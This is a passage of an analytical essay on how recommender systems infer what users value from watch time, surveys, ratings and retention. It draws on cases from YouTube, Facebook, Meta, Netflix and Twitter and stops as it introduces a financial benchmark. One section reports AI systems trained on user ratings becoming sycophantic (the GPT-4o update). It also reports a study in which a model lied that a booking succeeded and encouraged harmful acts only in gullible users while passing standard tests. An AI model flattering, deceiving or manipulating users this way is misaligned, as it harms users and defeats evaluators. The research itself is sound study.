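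Valued watch time is still measured in minutes, so the padded tap-repair videos from the earlier example would add more to it than the compact ones, as long as viewers gave them four stars.

Goodrow reports one case in which engagement matched what viewers said they wanted. Surveys had found that most viewers didn't want borderline content, meaning videos that come close to breaking YouTube's rules. When the company demoted salacious, tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Goodrow gives no comparable figure for the star ratings, such as how much ordinary watch time YouTube lost to gain valued watch time. YouTube also overrides viewers' satisfaction in some cases. For example, it tries not to recommend videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even though some viewers say they are very satisfied with them.

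### Facebook's points for conversation

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told its product teams to stop "focusing on helping you find relevant content" and aim for "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected people to spend less time on the site. At the end of the month, according to Nieman Lab, the company announced that its changes had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day, which Fortune (2018) put at about 5%. Facebook makes nearly all its money from advertising, so this is good evidence that a platform will sometimes give up viewing time.

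Facebook also had another motive for the change, which Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reconstructed from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, for the Wall Street Journal. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave, so the new goal rewarded those interactions.

Facebook measured success in points. A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the score with multipliers based on how the people involved were connected.

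Facebook's points system scored comments in an argument the same as comments in any other conversation. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If only a tenth of the comments counted as significant, that tenth was worth 48,000 likes before any multiplier. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

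The change worked by its own measures. In tests in August 2018, time on the site had fallen, as predicted, while comments were declining more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. But Facebook's data scientists had surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Hagey and Horwitz give neither the survey's wording nor the share of users who felt this way, so it is hard to judge how far users' opinions conflicted with the test results. One benefit the staff found was that people considered posts from close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But the staff who wrote one memo thought the harm done by the weight on comments and reshares exceeded this benefit.

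Publishers and politicians adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India. Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, but the parties were describing their own conduct. A team of Facebook data scientists cited Peretti's complaint in a memo that warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. A short test on a small share of users would have missed this adaptation, as in the model of competing creators.

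The staff proposed changes to the formula. One part of it raised a post's rank if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this part for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, when the team asked to extend the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, the metric Facebook had adopted to improve its users' well-being.

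Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, replied that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that the company had a team to deal with it. A spokesman added that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The spokesman's point is a fair answer to the claim that ranking causes polarisation in general, but it doesn't explain why users thought their feeds had got worse. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

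### One question under a Reel

Several companies now train their recommenders on survey answers. *USM* (2024) describes in-feed surveys as a way to catch bad experiences, because users supply far fewer negative signals than positive ones. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats a questionnaire answer as a direct reflection of "true satisfaction". The most detailed public figures come from Meta, which described its interest survey for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, in January 2026.

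Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of answers a day, but nearly all views still have no answer, and people who answer surveys differ from people who close them.

Weighting can partly correct for uneven response rates. Suppose frequent viewers make up 20% of users but give half the answers, and 50% of them report a match, compared with 30% of everybody else. The raw average is 40%. If each frequent viewer's answer counts 0.4 times and every other answer 1.6 times, both groups count in proportion to their size and the average falls to 34%. Analysts estimate each person's chance of answering from records such as age, region and past activity, then give more weight to people who were unlikely to answer. The method can't correct for differences that the records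 don't contain. If irritated viewers close the survey more often than contented viewers with the same age and habits, the result will still be too favourable.

Meta then trained a small model on the answers to estimate how any user would answer about any video. Its inputs are mainly the large ranking model's predictions, such as the chance that a user will like or share a video. From these, it learns which combinations of predicted behaviour tend to go with a good answer. A high estimate gives a video a modest boost in the final ranking, and a low one demotes it. The estimates also help choose which videos become candidates for ranking.

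Meta had previously used simple rules to guess from people's behaviour whether a video matched their interests. It checked both these rules and the new model against the survey answers, using three measures. Accuracy is the share of all guesses that were right. Precision is the share of videos flagged as a match that viewers also called a match. Recall is the share of videos viewers called a match that the method also flagged.

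| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rules | 59.5% | 48.3% | 45.4% |
| New model | 71.5% | 63.2% | 66.1% |

Each row is consistent only if about 39% of the surveyed videos counted as matches. For every 1,000 surveyed videos, that gives roughly the following numbers.

| | Earlier rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and viewer agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Flagged, but viewer disagreed | 191 | 151 |
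| Not flagged, but viewer called it a match | 215 | 133 |
| Not flagged, and viewer agreed | 416 | 456 |

The earlier rules flagged 369 videos, and 178 of those flags were correct, a precision of 48.3%. This doesn't mean that users rejected half of what Facebook recommended, because it leaves out the 631 videos that the rules didn't flag. The rules performed poorly, since flagging videos at random would have had a precision of 39%, and never flagging any would have been accurate 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules.

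Users may have wanted some of the videos in the remaining 61%. Meta reduced the five possible answers to two before training, and didn't say in its post which answers it counted as positive. If it counted "a moderate amount" as negative, users may have welcomed many of those videos. A person can also enjoy a video unrelated to their interests.

Meta tested the new ranking on over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. If the 5.4% rise is relative to an initial 39%, high ratings rose to about 41%. The post doesn't give the test's length or margins of error.

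The main weakness is that Meta trained the ranking to improve the answers to one question and then judged it by the same question. The test does show that the model's predictions work on videos that nobody had rated, which matters because so few views get an answer. But if the question measures the wrong thing, neither the training nor the test will reveal the error. Someone trying to give up gambling could truthfully report that a betting video matches their interests a great deal. In a stronger test, Meta would ask both groups a different question, such as whether they were glad a week later to have spent the time.

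### Which answers predict a return visit

Meta also reports that every use of the interest model improved its main measures of retention (whether users come back). Other platforms also pursue satisfaction in order to retain users. A YouTube employee quoted by Social Media Today said the company maximises long-term satisfaction "so viewers keep coming back".

In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested how well survey answers predict retention. They collected nearly 200,000 answers in 18 countries, showing each viewer one of three questions straight after a video. One was the interest question from Reels, another was "Was this video worth your time?", and the third asked how likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more posts like this one. The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would come back the next day, first from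 behaviour records alone and then with the survey answer added.

| Information used | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that it is the better question for a recommender to learn from. Their conclusion follows if the aim is to predict return visits. It isn't very surprising that asking people whether they will return helps predict whether they do.

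Of the three questions, the one in the third row, "Was this video worth your time?", comes closest to measuring benefit by the user's own standards. The answers had no detectable relationship with whether the person came back the next day, so perceived worth and next-day retention seem to be different things. But one video is a small part of a visit, and a feed that is consistently worth people's time may still keep them for longer.

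The researchers put the winning question into a live ranking. For each user and video, a model estimates the probability *p* of a positive answer, and the system adjusts the old score:

- if *p* is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus;
- if *p* is below 0.38, it subtracts an amount proportional to 0.38 − *p*;
- otherwise it leaves the score alone.

In a 14-day test, reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Users seem to have got a somewhat better feed, but this barely showed in retention. If chance had pushed the sessions figure slightly below zero, a company that judged changes by sessions would have had a reason to reject this one. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test can't establish longer-run value to users.

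Retention is a useful measure because it covers the whole experience, which makes it harder to raise with a misleading thumbnail than clicks are. People who get nothing from an app also tend to leave in the end. But retention detects harm only when the harm is bad enough to drive someone away. In the two-selves model, a feed could lose nearly all its value to a user before that user quit. Habit and the fear of missing out can also keep people coming back, as the studies that paid users to leave suggest. And retention counts some successes as failures, since a viewer who came to learn how to tile a bathroom has less reason to visit once the bathroom is finished.

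### Interests that users can edit

A platform can also let people correct its guesses about their interests. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this on Instagram and Facebook. A language model reads a user's recent activity and lists their interests in plain words, such as "painting" or "reality TV". The system keeps an interest only if at least three past events support it. Users can see part of the list, delete entries and add their own, and their edits take priority over anything the system infers later. The recommender then searches for videos that match the list and gives them an advantage in the ranking, partly by reserving some of the top places for them.

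In one review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. This favours the companies, because it suggests that behaviour reveals people's interests quite well, at least after filtering. In 41% of rejections, the user had watched the content without any personal interest in it, and in another 29% the interest had passed. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives the example of someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. People finish videos because they enjoy them, are frightened or are checking a claim, and watch time isn't a reliable way to tell these reasons apart.

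Guo and colleagues compared Reels that matched an interest the user had declared with other Reels recommended to the same group of users. They also compared the matching Reels with videos people had found through Instagram's search.

| Declared-interest Reels | Against other recommended Reels | Against videos found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Like rate | 11.55% against 9.90% | 1.9 times as high |
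| Viewing time per showing | 10% lower | 26% higher |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points more | 8.4 percentage points fewer |

In the Reels feed, videos that matched users' declared interests did better than the others on likes but worse on viewing time, so a company would show more of them if it judged by likes than if it judged by viewing time. For every tap on a "less like this" style control, users tapped "more like this" style controls 6.44 times on declared-interest Reels and 2.95 times on the others. In the experiment on ideal preferences, people similarly chose ideal articles less often but felt better off for reading them.

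These comparisons weren't randomised, however. Declared-interest videos may be shorter, or the system may choose them less well because it has little history for a new interest. People who like a topic enough to type it in may also press "like" more readily. Guo and colleagues did run randomised tests, but those measured whether edits took effect. The full system raised the share of newly declared interests that got a matching video on the same day by 33.5 percentage points. Nobody asked these users whether they were better off with the edited feed.

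### Clicks, baskets and orders

Online shops have signals that video feeds lack, because their customers spend money. Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025), in *Clicks Versus Conversion*, tested how much the choice of signal matters at Digitec Galaxus, a large Swiss retailer. They trained three versions of the recommender that suggests similar items on a product page, one to predict clicks, one to predict additions to the basket and one to predict orders. Each had the same number of training examples and the same kinds of product information. A fourth group of customers saw the suggestions in order of similarity, without a trained ranking.

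The test ran for twelve days, with about 1.8 million displays of the recommender per group. The version trained on clicks didn't significantly increase clicks, probably because the similarity ranking already captured what people click on. The version trained on orders got slightly fewer clicks than the untrained ranking but more orders, and it increased sales value significantly more than the click version did. Its gain was more than five times as large, but the exact multiple means little because the click version's gain wasn't distinguishable from zero. All the versions showed customers new products at a similar rate.

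This is clean evidence that a recommender trained on one relevance signal can do poorly on another, even when the second follows directly from the first. It also weakens a common argument for training on clicks, which is that they are plentiful, since earlier tests at the company found that the click model had stopped improving with more data.

However, the test measured sales value, which is the shop's goal. If a customer buys a lamp for 80 francs when one for 50 would have suited them just as well, sales value rises by 30 francs and the customer is 30 francs worse off. Sales value also rises when someone buys something they later regret. Some of the gain may not be new sales. The order model's second most important input was whether the customer had seen an item before, so the test may have credited the recommender with purchases that people would have made from another page. An order is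 probably better evidence of utility than a click, but this test can't show how much better.

### Ranking compared with no ranking

Platforms' strongest claim for their recommenders is that users are less happy without them. In September 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by up to 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports his explanation that such a feed fills up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. Australia was then consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off.

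Constantin objects that the bill's supporters want people to spend less time on the platform, so they would count the drop in engagement Mosseri warns about as a success. This doesn't answer the point about satisfaction. Constantin's article also makes a better objection, that brands post so much partly because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. This objection applies to the Twitter audit too.

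Other evidence supports Mosseri to some extent. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, published documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had taken from Facebook. One of them is an internal presentation from 2018 titled "Is Ranking Good?", in which an employee, who was not trying to persuade the public, calls the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal". The employee says that people prefer ranked feeds and immediately use Facebook less when ranking is off, but also argues that ranking makes friendships shallower, because people can add friends freely if the algorithm hides their dull posts. In the independent audit of Twitter, users also liked the ranked posts slightly better than the newest ones, though the result was the opposite for political posts.

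Most people are therefore probably more satisfied with a ranked feed than with a chronological one. Mosseri's "sharply" is harder to assess without the question, the numbers or the length of the test. The length matters because people who have just lost a familiar feed may be annoyed for a week, then adapt by unfollowing a few brands. More importantly, a feed ranked by engagement could easily beat a chronological one and still be much worse for users than a feed ranked by what they value.

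### The tests that companies keep to themselves

In Meta's published tests, survey answers and engagement improve together, but these tests may not be typical, because companies may not launch or publish changes that reduce engagement. Suppose a company tries 100 changes that improve survey answers, and 60 of them reduce retention. If it launches only the other 40 and publishes a few of those, readers will see satisfaction and retention rise together every time, even though they conflicted in most of the tests. Companies do hold back at least some changes for this reason. In 2020, Facebook decided not to extend a repair at the expense of its main metric.

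The documents that Cameron and colleagues released include internal Facebook studies of this kind. Two describe surveys that tested changes to the meaningful-interactions metric, and another compares posts that users found worth their time with the company's demotions. Facebook was evidently measuring the gap between its signals and users' opinions, and outsiders learned of this because an employee copied the files.

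Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, since a detailed account of a ranking test helps competitors and spammers. They also change which results they celebrate. In 2018 Facebook presented a 5% fall in time spent as good for its community. In 2025, according to PPC Land (2026), Meta presented a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook as an achievement of its improved recommendations. Either change could have been good for users, but judging that would require the survey answers from both periods, including those from tests of changes the company rejected.

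## What ratings and satisfaction answers measure

Meta and YouTube survey their viewers because they expect the answers to show what people value better than clicks do. This is reasonable because people rate something after experiencing it, so they can report disappointment, and because they have to form an opinion to give a rating. But film sites and music services have collected ratings for decades, and researchers have found several ways in which ratings mislead.

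### Ratings of things people chose

People mostly rate what they chose to watch or hear, and they choose what they expect to like. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, measured this selection on MovieLens, a non-commercial film site that a University of Minnesota laboratory runs. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site asked members to predict their ratings of films they hadn't seen. Members later rated 10.2% of the films for which they had predicted five stars, but only 0.6% of those for which they had predicted one star.

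Suppose 1,000 people correctly expect that they would give a film five stars, and another 1,000 correctly expect that they would give it one. If 10.2% of the first group and 0.6% of the second rated the film, the site would collect 102 five-star ratings and 6 one-star ratings. The film would average 4.8 stars, although the average over all 2,000 people would be 3.

To learn how people would rate the items they haven't rated, researchers have to get them to rate items they didn't choose. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* describes a 2006 study of this kind with 35,786 listeners of Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) compares two sets of Yahoo Music ratings from the same 2,361 users. When users picked the songs, one star was the most common rating, followed by five stars. When they rated ten songs drawn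 at random, one star was again the most common, each higher rating was less common than the one before, and very few songs got high marks. The typical listener wouldn't like most songs, but this isn't visible in the ratings people volunteer.

LaunchCast listeners gave one star to many of the songs they chose to rate, which shows that people don't only rate songs they like. Their ratings could influence what their station played, so one star may have been partly a request to stop playing a song.

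A recommender trained on volunteered ratings can be wrong about the items people don't choose to rate. Offline evaluation won't reveal the error if the ratings held out for testing were volunteered too. Analysts can give more weight to the kinds of rating that people seldom leave, as Meta does with its survey answers, but they can't reweight ratings that don't exist. In the popular-and-niche model, for example, a fan who never sees the niche item doesn't rate it, so there is no rating to reweight.

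### The same film on another day

Chen and colleagues also examined 1,444 cases in which a member had rated the same film twice, with a median gap of three years. The two ratings were identical only 49% of the time, but most changes must have been modest, because the correlation between the two ratings was 0.86 and the two ratings put a member's films in the same order 86% of the time. *Tensor-based Collaborative Filtering With Smooth Ratings Scale* (2022) cites evidence that people often change their minds about a film within a few weeks.

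Noise in people's ratings can decide which recommender looks best. In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (2017), people rated the same items in five separate rounds, and researchers scored three recommenders against those ratings. They used the measure from Netflix's prediction contest, root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. One of the three recommenders could come out best or worst, even though the users and items stayed the same.

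Random changes of mood mostly cancel out when many people rate an item, but differences in how people use the scale cancel less easily. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) tried to predict individual song ratings from the user's average rating of other songs and from other users' average rating of the same song. The user's average was the better predictor. The MovieLens data show the same pattern, with individual ratings correlating at 0.31 with the user's average and 0.25 with the film's.

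A recommender can correct for generous ratings by subtracting each user's average rating. The adjusted ratings show that someone liked one film more than another, but they don't show whether a person who gives everything four stars is easily pleased or just polite.

### Other people's votes

Most sites show people how others have rated an item before asking for their own opinion. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the effect of this in a randomised experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They manipulated the scores of 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. They did this by casting a single first vote (Smithsonian Magazine, *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*).

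A comment that started with an extra upvote was 32% more likely than an untouched one to get an upvote from the next reader, and its final score was 25% higher on average. An extra downvote attracted some more downvotes, but other readers corrected it with upvotes, so it had no such lasting effect. The extra upvote raised scores for comments under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news.

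The experiment used comments on one site, and Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, asked whether its readers were unusually positive to begin with. The percentages may not carry over to films or shops. But the experiment shows that a high average can partly reflect chance early votes, and it suggests that collecting more ratings won't necessarily fix this, because later voters see the earlier votes.

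A recommender can influence ratings in a similar way by displaying its own prediction. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which a displayed prediction pulled people's ratings towards it. Suppose a member would have given a film three stars, but sees the site's prediction of four and gives it 3.5. The recommender's measured error halves, although its prediction is no closer to the member's taste.

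### Stars are an order, not a quantity

Four stars is better than three, and three is better than two, but the two steps may not be equal. The scale is ordinal, whereas averaging assumes an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal differences.

The value assigned to each star can change which film ranks higher. Suppose everyone gives film A four stars, while half the audience gives film B five and the other half gives it two. A averages 4 and B averages 3.5, so A ranks higher. But suppose one to five stars are really worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 to the people who give them. Then A is worth 3 on average and B is worth 5.5. Both scorings keep the stars in the same order, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which is right. If people give five stars to everything from a very good evening to a film that changed their life, the scale will understate what fans get from their favourites.

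In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) recall that Xavier Amatriain made this complaint in a 2011 blog post, and they think standard practice has changed little since. Researchers have largely moved from predicting star ratings to producing ranked lists, and from RMSE to NDCG, precision and recall, which removes some of the bad arithmetic. But many of the new tests treat a click as the right answer, and clicks are also a doubtful signal.

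Said and colleagues, who describe their paper as a provocation, support their argument with a review of research on evaluation from 2017 to 2022. In that review, 32% of the papers used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer. Many still included RMSE or a closely related metric. These counts suggest that researchers who study evaluation rarely check whether a second kind of measure would agree with the first, though they don't show that any particular result is wrong.

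### Why Netflix gave up stars

Netflix relied completely on ratings when it began to personalise its suggestions, according to its product chief, Todd Yellin. Variety reports that the company once held over 10 billion ratings, and that more than half of its members had rated more than 50 titles. In April 2017, Netflix replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.

Netflix dropped star ratings partly because they disagreed with what members watched. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) gives Yellin's example of a member who gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film, but watches the Sandler film ten times more often. "What you do versus what you say you like are different things," Yellin said. Netflix considered viewing more informative than ratings.

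Another reason Netflix replaced stars with thumbs was that members didn't understand what the stars were for. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that people were used to shops and review sites, where a rating goes into a public average. On Netflix, it only affected the member's own suggestions. A member who thinks they are reviewing films for others may well give an excellent documentary five stars for its quality. The headline of Quartz's *Netflix doesn't care whether you think the film is good* sums up the change. Netflix wanted to know whether members had liked a film, but their stars may have been honest judgements of how good it was.

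But this doesn't make viewing a true measure of what members want. If a member watches a comedy ten times, it probably suited ten tired evenings, but that is little evidence of whether they would have been glad of a push towards the documentary on one of them. The experiment on ideal preferences found a similar gap between what people chose to read and what they felt better off for reading. Star ratings can't show whether one evening with the documentary was worth more than ten with the comedy, because nobody knows how much better five stars is than three. A company that sells subscriptions also has its own reasons to prefer the film people play more often.

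Netflix found in tests that it got 200% more ratings with thumbs than with stars, but the number of ratings is itself a measure of engagement. With a single thumbs-up, viewers also rate a pleasant film the same as a favourite. Netflix apparently came to want that distinction, since it later added a double thumbs-up to learn more about what members love.

### Value as a hidden variable

If neither behaviour nor ratings can be trusted alone, a company might combine them. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) treats value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation and works out how strongly each behaviour indicates it. Milli, Belli and Hardt tried this on Twitter, using three days of data on automatically selected phone notifications.

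To connect the hidden variable to the data, the method needs one anchor, a behaviour whose meaning is known in advance. It uses presses of the "See less often" button, on the assumption that nobody presses it on something they value. The like button was not used because people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

Here is a simplified version of the reasoning, with invented numbers. Suppose half of all notifications are unwanted, and users press the button on 1% of the total. All of those presses fall on the unwanted half, so users press it on 2% of unwanted notifications. Now take the notifications that led to a retweet, and suppose users pressed the button on 0.2% of them. If the 2% rate holds in this group too, a tenth of the group must be unwanted, and a retweet implies a 90% chance of value. In general:

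chance that an item was unwanted, given a behaviour = (press rate among items with that behaviour) / (press rate among unwanted items)

The real model is more complicated because the press rate varies. People often click on a notification to see what it is before asking for fewer like it. An early version ignored this, and most behaviours appeared to be signs that a notification was unwanted. Milli, Belli and Hardt then let the press rate depend on whether the user had clicked on the notification or opened it from the phone's home screen. The table gives the estimated chance that the user valued the notification for some of the behaviours, starting from an assumed 50% before any behaviour is known.

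| Behaviour | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Clicked on a link in the tweet | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Lingered for more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

The method is appealing because nobody has to set the weight of each behaviour by hand. It also picks up combinations that a weighted sum would miss. For example, a long stay in the app is good evidence of value if a notification brought the user there (91%), but weaker evidence if the user was already in the app (64%).

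The assumption that people don't press "See less often" on things they value is fairly safe, although someone might like an author's posts and still want fewer alerts about them. More depends on the assumption that, after the model accounts for clicks and opens, people are equally likely to press the button on an unwanted item whatever else they did with it. Someone who is angered by a tweet may reply to it instead of pressing the button. If so, replies will coincide with few presses, and the formula will count them as a sign of value. The final version gives a figure of 93% for replies, whereas Epstein and colleagues found almost no relation between users' values and the values in the posts they replied to. The settings differ, but one would expect this conflict if the assumption failed.

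Content that is hard to stop watching would cause the same problem. People hooked on a string of videos don't stop to press a button, even if they regret the hour afterwards. The method would then count their continued watching as strong evidence of value, which is the mistake it was meant to avoid.

The model also relies on an assumption to separate clicks on wanted notifications from clicks on unwanted ones. Milli, Belli and Hardt compared notifications sent at random with ones the algorithm had picked, and assumed that none of the random ones were valuable and that half of the algorithm's picks were. They warn that if the algorithm had been tuned for clicks, its picks could attract more clicks for reasons other than value.

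The published check was whether the estimates looked sensible, for example whether a retweet counted for more than a click. Milli, Belli and Hardt suggest better checks, such as comparing the estimates with survey answers or seeing whether more users complain or leave when the platform ranks by the estimates. Until someone runs such checks, the method consistently turns one explicit signal into many weights, but those weights can be no better than the signal.

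### Satisfied with worse advice

People know whether they enjoyed a film, but in other areas they can't easily judge what they received, and their satisfaction may then depend on something else. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* with 64 people at a university, 60 of whom gave usable data.

Each participant played one of three invented investors, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed four shares. Participants ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored each share by how many of the investor's three preferences it met. The researchers measured the quality of the advice by the rank correlation between the participant's ranking and the expert's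 scores. Guessing would give an average correlation of 0.

One group compared an adviser that ignored the investor's preferences with one that used them. The other compared two personalised advisers, one with an extroverted manner and one with a conscientious manner. The last two columns are ratings from 1 to 7.

| Adviser | Agreement with the expert | Satisfied overall | Willing to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
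| Not personalised | 0.11 | 5.35 | 5.31 |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 5.69 | 5.48 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.27 | 4.89 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.58 | 5.46 |

Participants were clearly more willing to use the extroverted adviser, although their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to it. It used more positive language and tended to pass over a share's serious drawbacks.

The evidence that people prefer worse advice is weaker than it looks. Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the difference in quality between the two personalities, and the difference in overall satisfaction could be due to chance. The other group provides better evidence. When the personalised adviser had understood most of the investor's preferences, agreement with the expert rose from 0.11 to 0.48, a statistically significant improvement. Satisfaction rose only from 5.43 to 5.81, which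 was not significant at the usual level. When the adviser had misunderstood the preferences, agreement fell to −0.23, so participants tended to favour the wrong shares.

A study this small can't rule out a moderate link between satisfaction and quality. The participants were also judging advice for an imaginary person and had no money at stake. Someone investing their own savings might ask harder questions. But they would still have to rate the adviser long before knowing how the investment turned out, when a pleasant, confident adviser has an advantage.

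### Training on thumbs

If users rate a pleasant manner highly, training on their ratings will produce more of it. Chat assistants can learn from the same sort of feedback as recommender systems. One unusually well-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

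OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Because several things changed at once, the case doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

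OpenAI's A/B test before the launch gave good results. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, among other things, so a model that had learned to please people could be expected to pass. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the test liked it. The company had no test for flattery at that stage. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

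In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly let a chat model talk to simulated users, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from them, and trained the model to give more of the answers the users liked. In one setting, the model was supposed to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through.

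In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence. Williams and colleagues made 2% of them gullible people who rewarded the model for encouraging them, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging the 2% and giving everyone else sound advice. Such a model would look excellent if judged by its average rating. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the problem either, because the model scored the same on them before and after training.

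Williams and colleagues also tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but the booking assistant began talking users out of their trips instead of lying to them.

All the users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers' instructions made some of them reward harm. The results therefore don't show how common such users are or how real ones would respond. But they show that a model can, without being told to, find a small group of users whose ratings are a poor guide to their interests. A recommender that learns from each user's ratings could do the same.

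### When a rating adds to a click

Despite these defects, people know things about their own tastes that their records don't contain. MovieLens collected members' guesses of how they would rate films, and in 551 cases the member gave a real rating at least a day later. Chen and colleagues compared these guesses with the site's own predictions and with models trained on up to 33 million ratings. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for the trained models. Adding the guesses to all the information the models used reduced the average squared error by 26%.

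A member's guesses about other films could not replace a guess about the film itself, so the extra knowledge seems to concern the particular film. Perhaps a friend had recommended it, or the trailer had put the member off. Members had a larger advantage over the models for films with few ratings. For old films that thousands of people had rated, the models did as well as the members or better, so asking would have added little. Asking also takes many prompts for each answer, since members left 98.8% of them unanswered.

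The study tests whether people can predict their own ratings, but a rating is not the same as utility. A member who gives every serious documentary five stars out of respect could predict those ratings perfectly. Finding out whether the documentaries did the member any good would require a different question, probably asked later.

A rating is most useful when users have to click before they experience something and can judge it afterwards. Even a noisy rating would distinguish readers who were disappointed after clicking a teaser headline from those who were satisfied, provided the company asks a random sample of readers and doesn't show them anyone else's answer. A rating adds much less when people can't tell whether they were well served, as with investment advice, or when the system has learned to win good ratings by flattery. In those cases researchers need a standard that doesn't depend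 on how the user feels at the end of the conversation.

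## Conv-FinRe, a test that infers investors' utility from their choices

Investors can be satisfied with bad advice, so their satisfaction is a poor standard for judging a financial recommender. Wang, Han and colleagues (February 2026) tried to build a better one in their benchmark *Conv-FinRe*. They object that most benchmarks count a recommendation as correct if it matches what the user chose, although investors often react to short-term noise and emotion and act against their own long-term goals. They estimate what each investor cares about from all of that person's choices together, and score language models against both the choices (a behavioural reference) and this estimate (an attempt at a utility reference).

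### Ten people and ten shares

Ten participants filled in a questionnaire about their finances, experience and attitude to risk. They then used a trading simulation with the real share prices of ten large US companies, including Procter & Gamble, Exxon Mobil, Amazon and Tesla, over 30 trading days in August and September 2025. Each participant made 23 decisions about what to buy, for a total of 230.

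Wang and colleagues turned these records into written conversations. Each opens with a short interview based on the questionnaire. Then, at each step, three invented advisers recommend shares, and the investor picks one and gives a reason. The picks are real, but the participants based them on prices and their own results. The researchers added the advisers and the reasons afterwards. Three experts rated the plausibility of a sample of ten conversations at 8.1 out of 9 on average.

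The language model under test reads the conversation so far and the current market figures, then ranks all ten shares. The researchers compare its ranking with four references:

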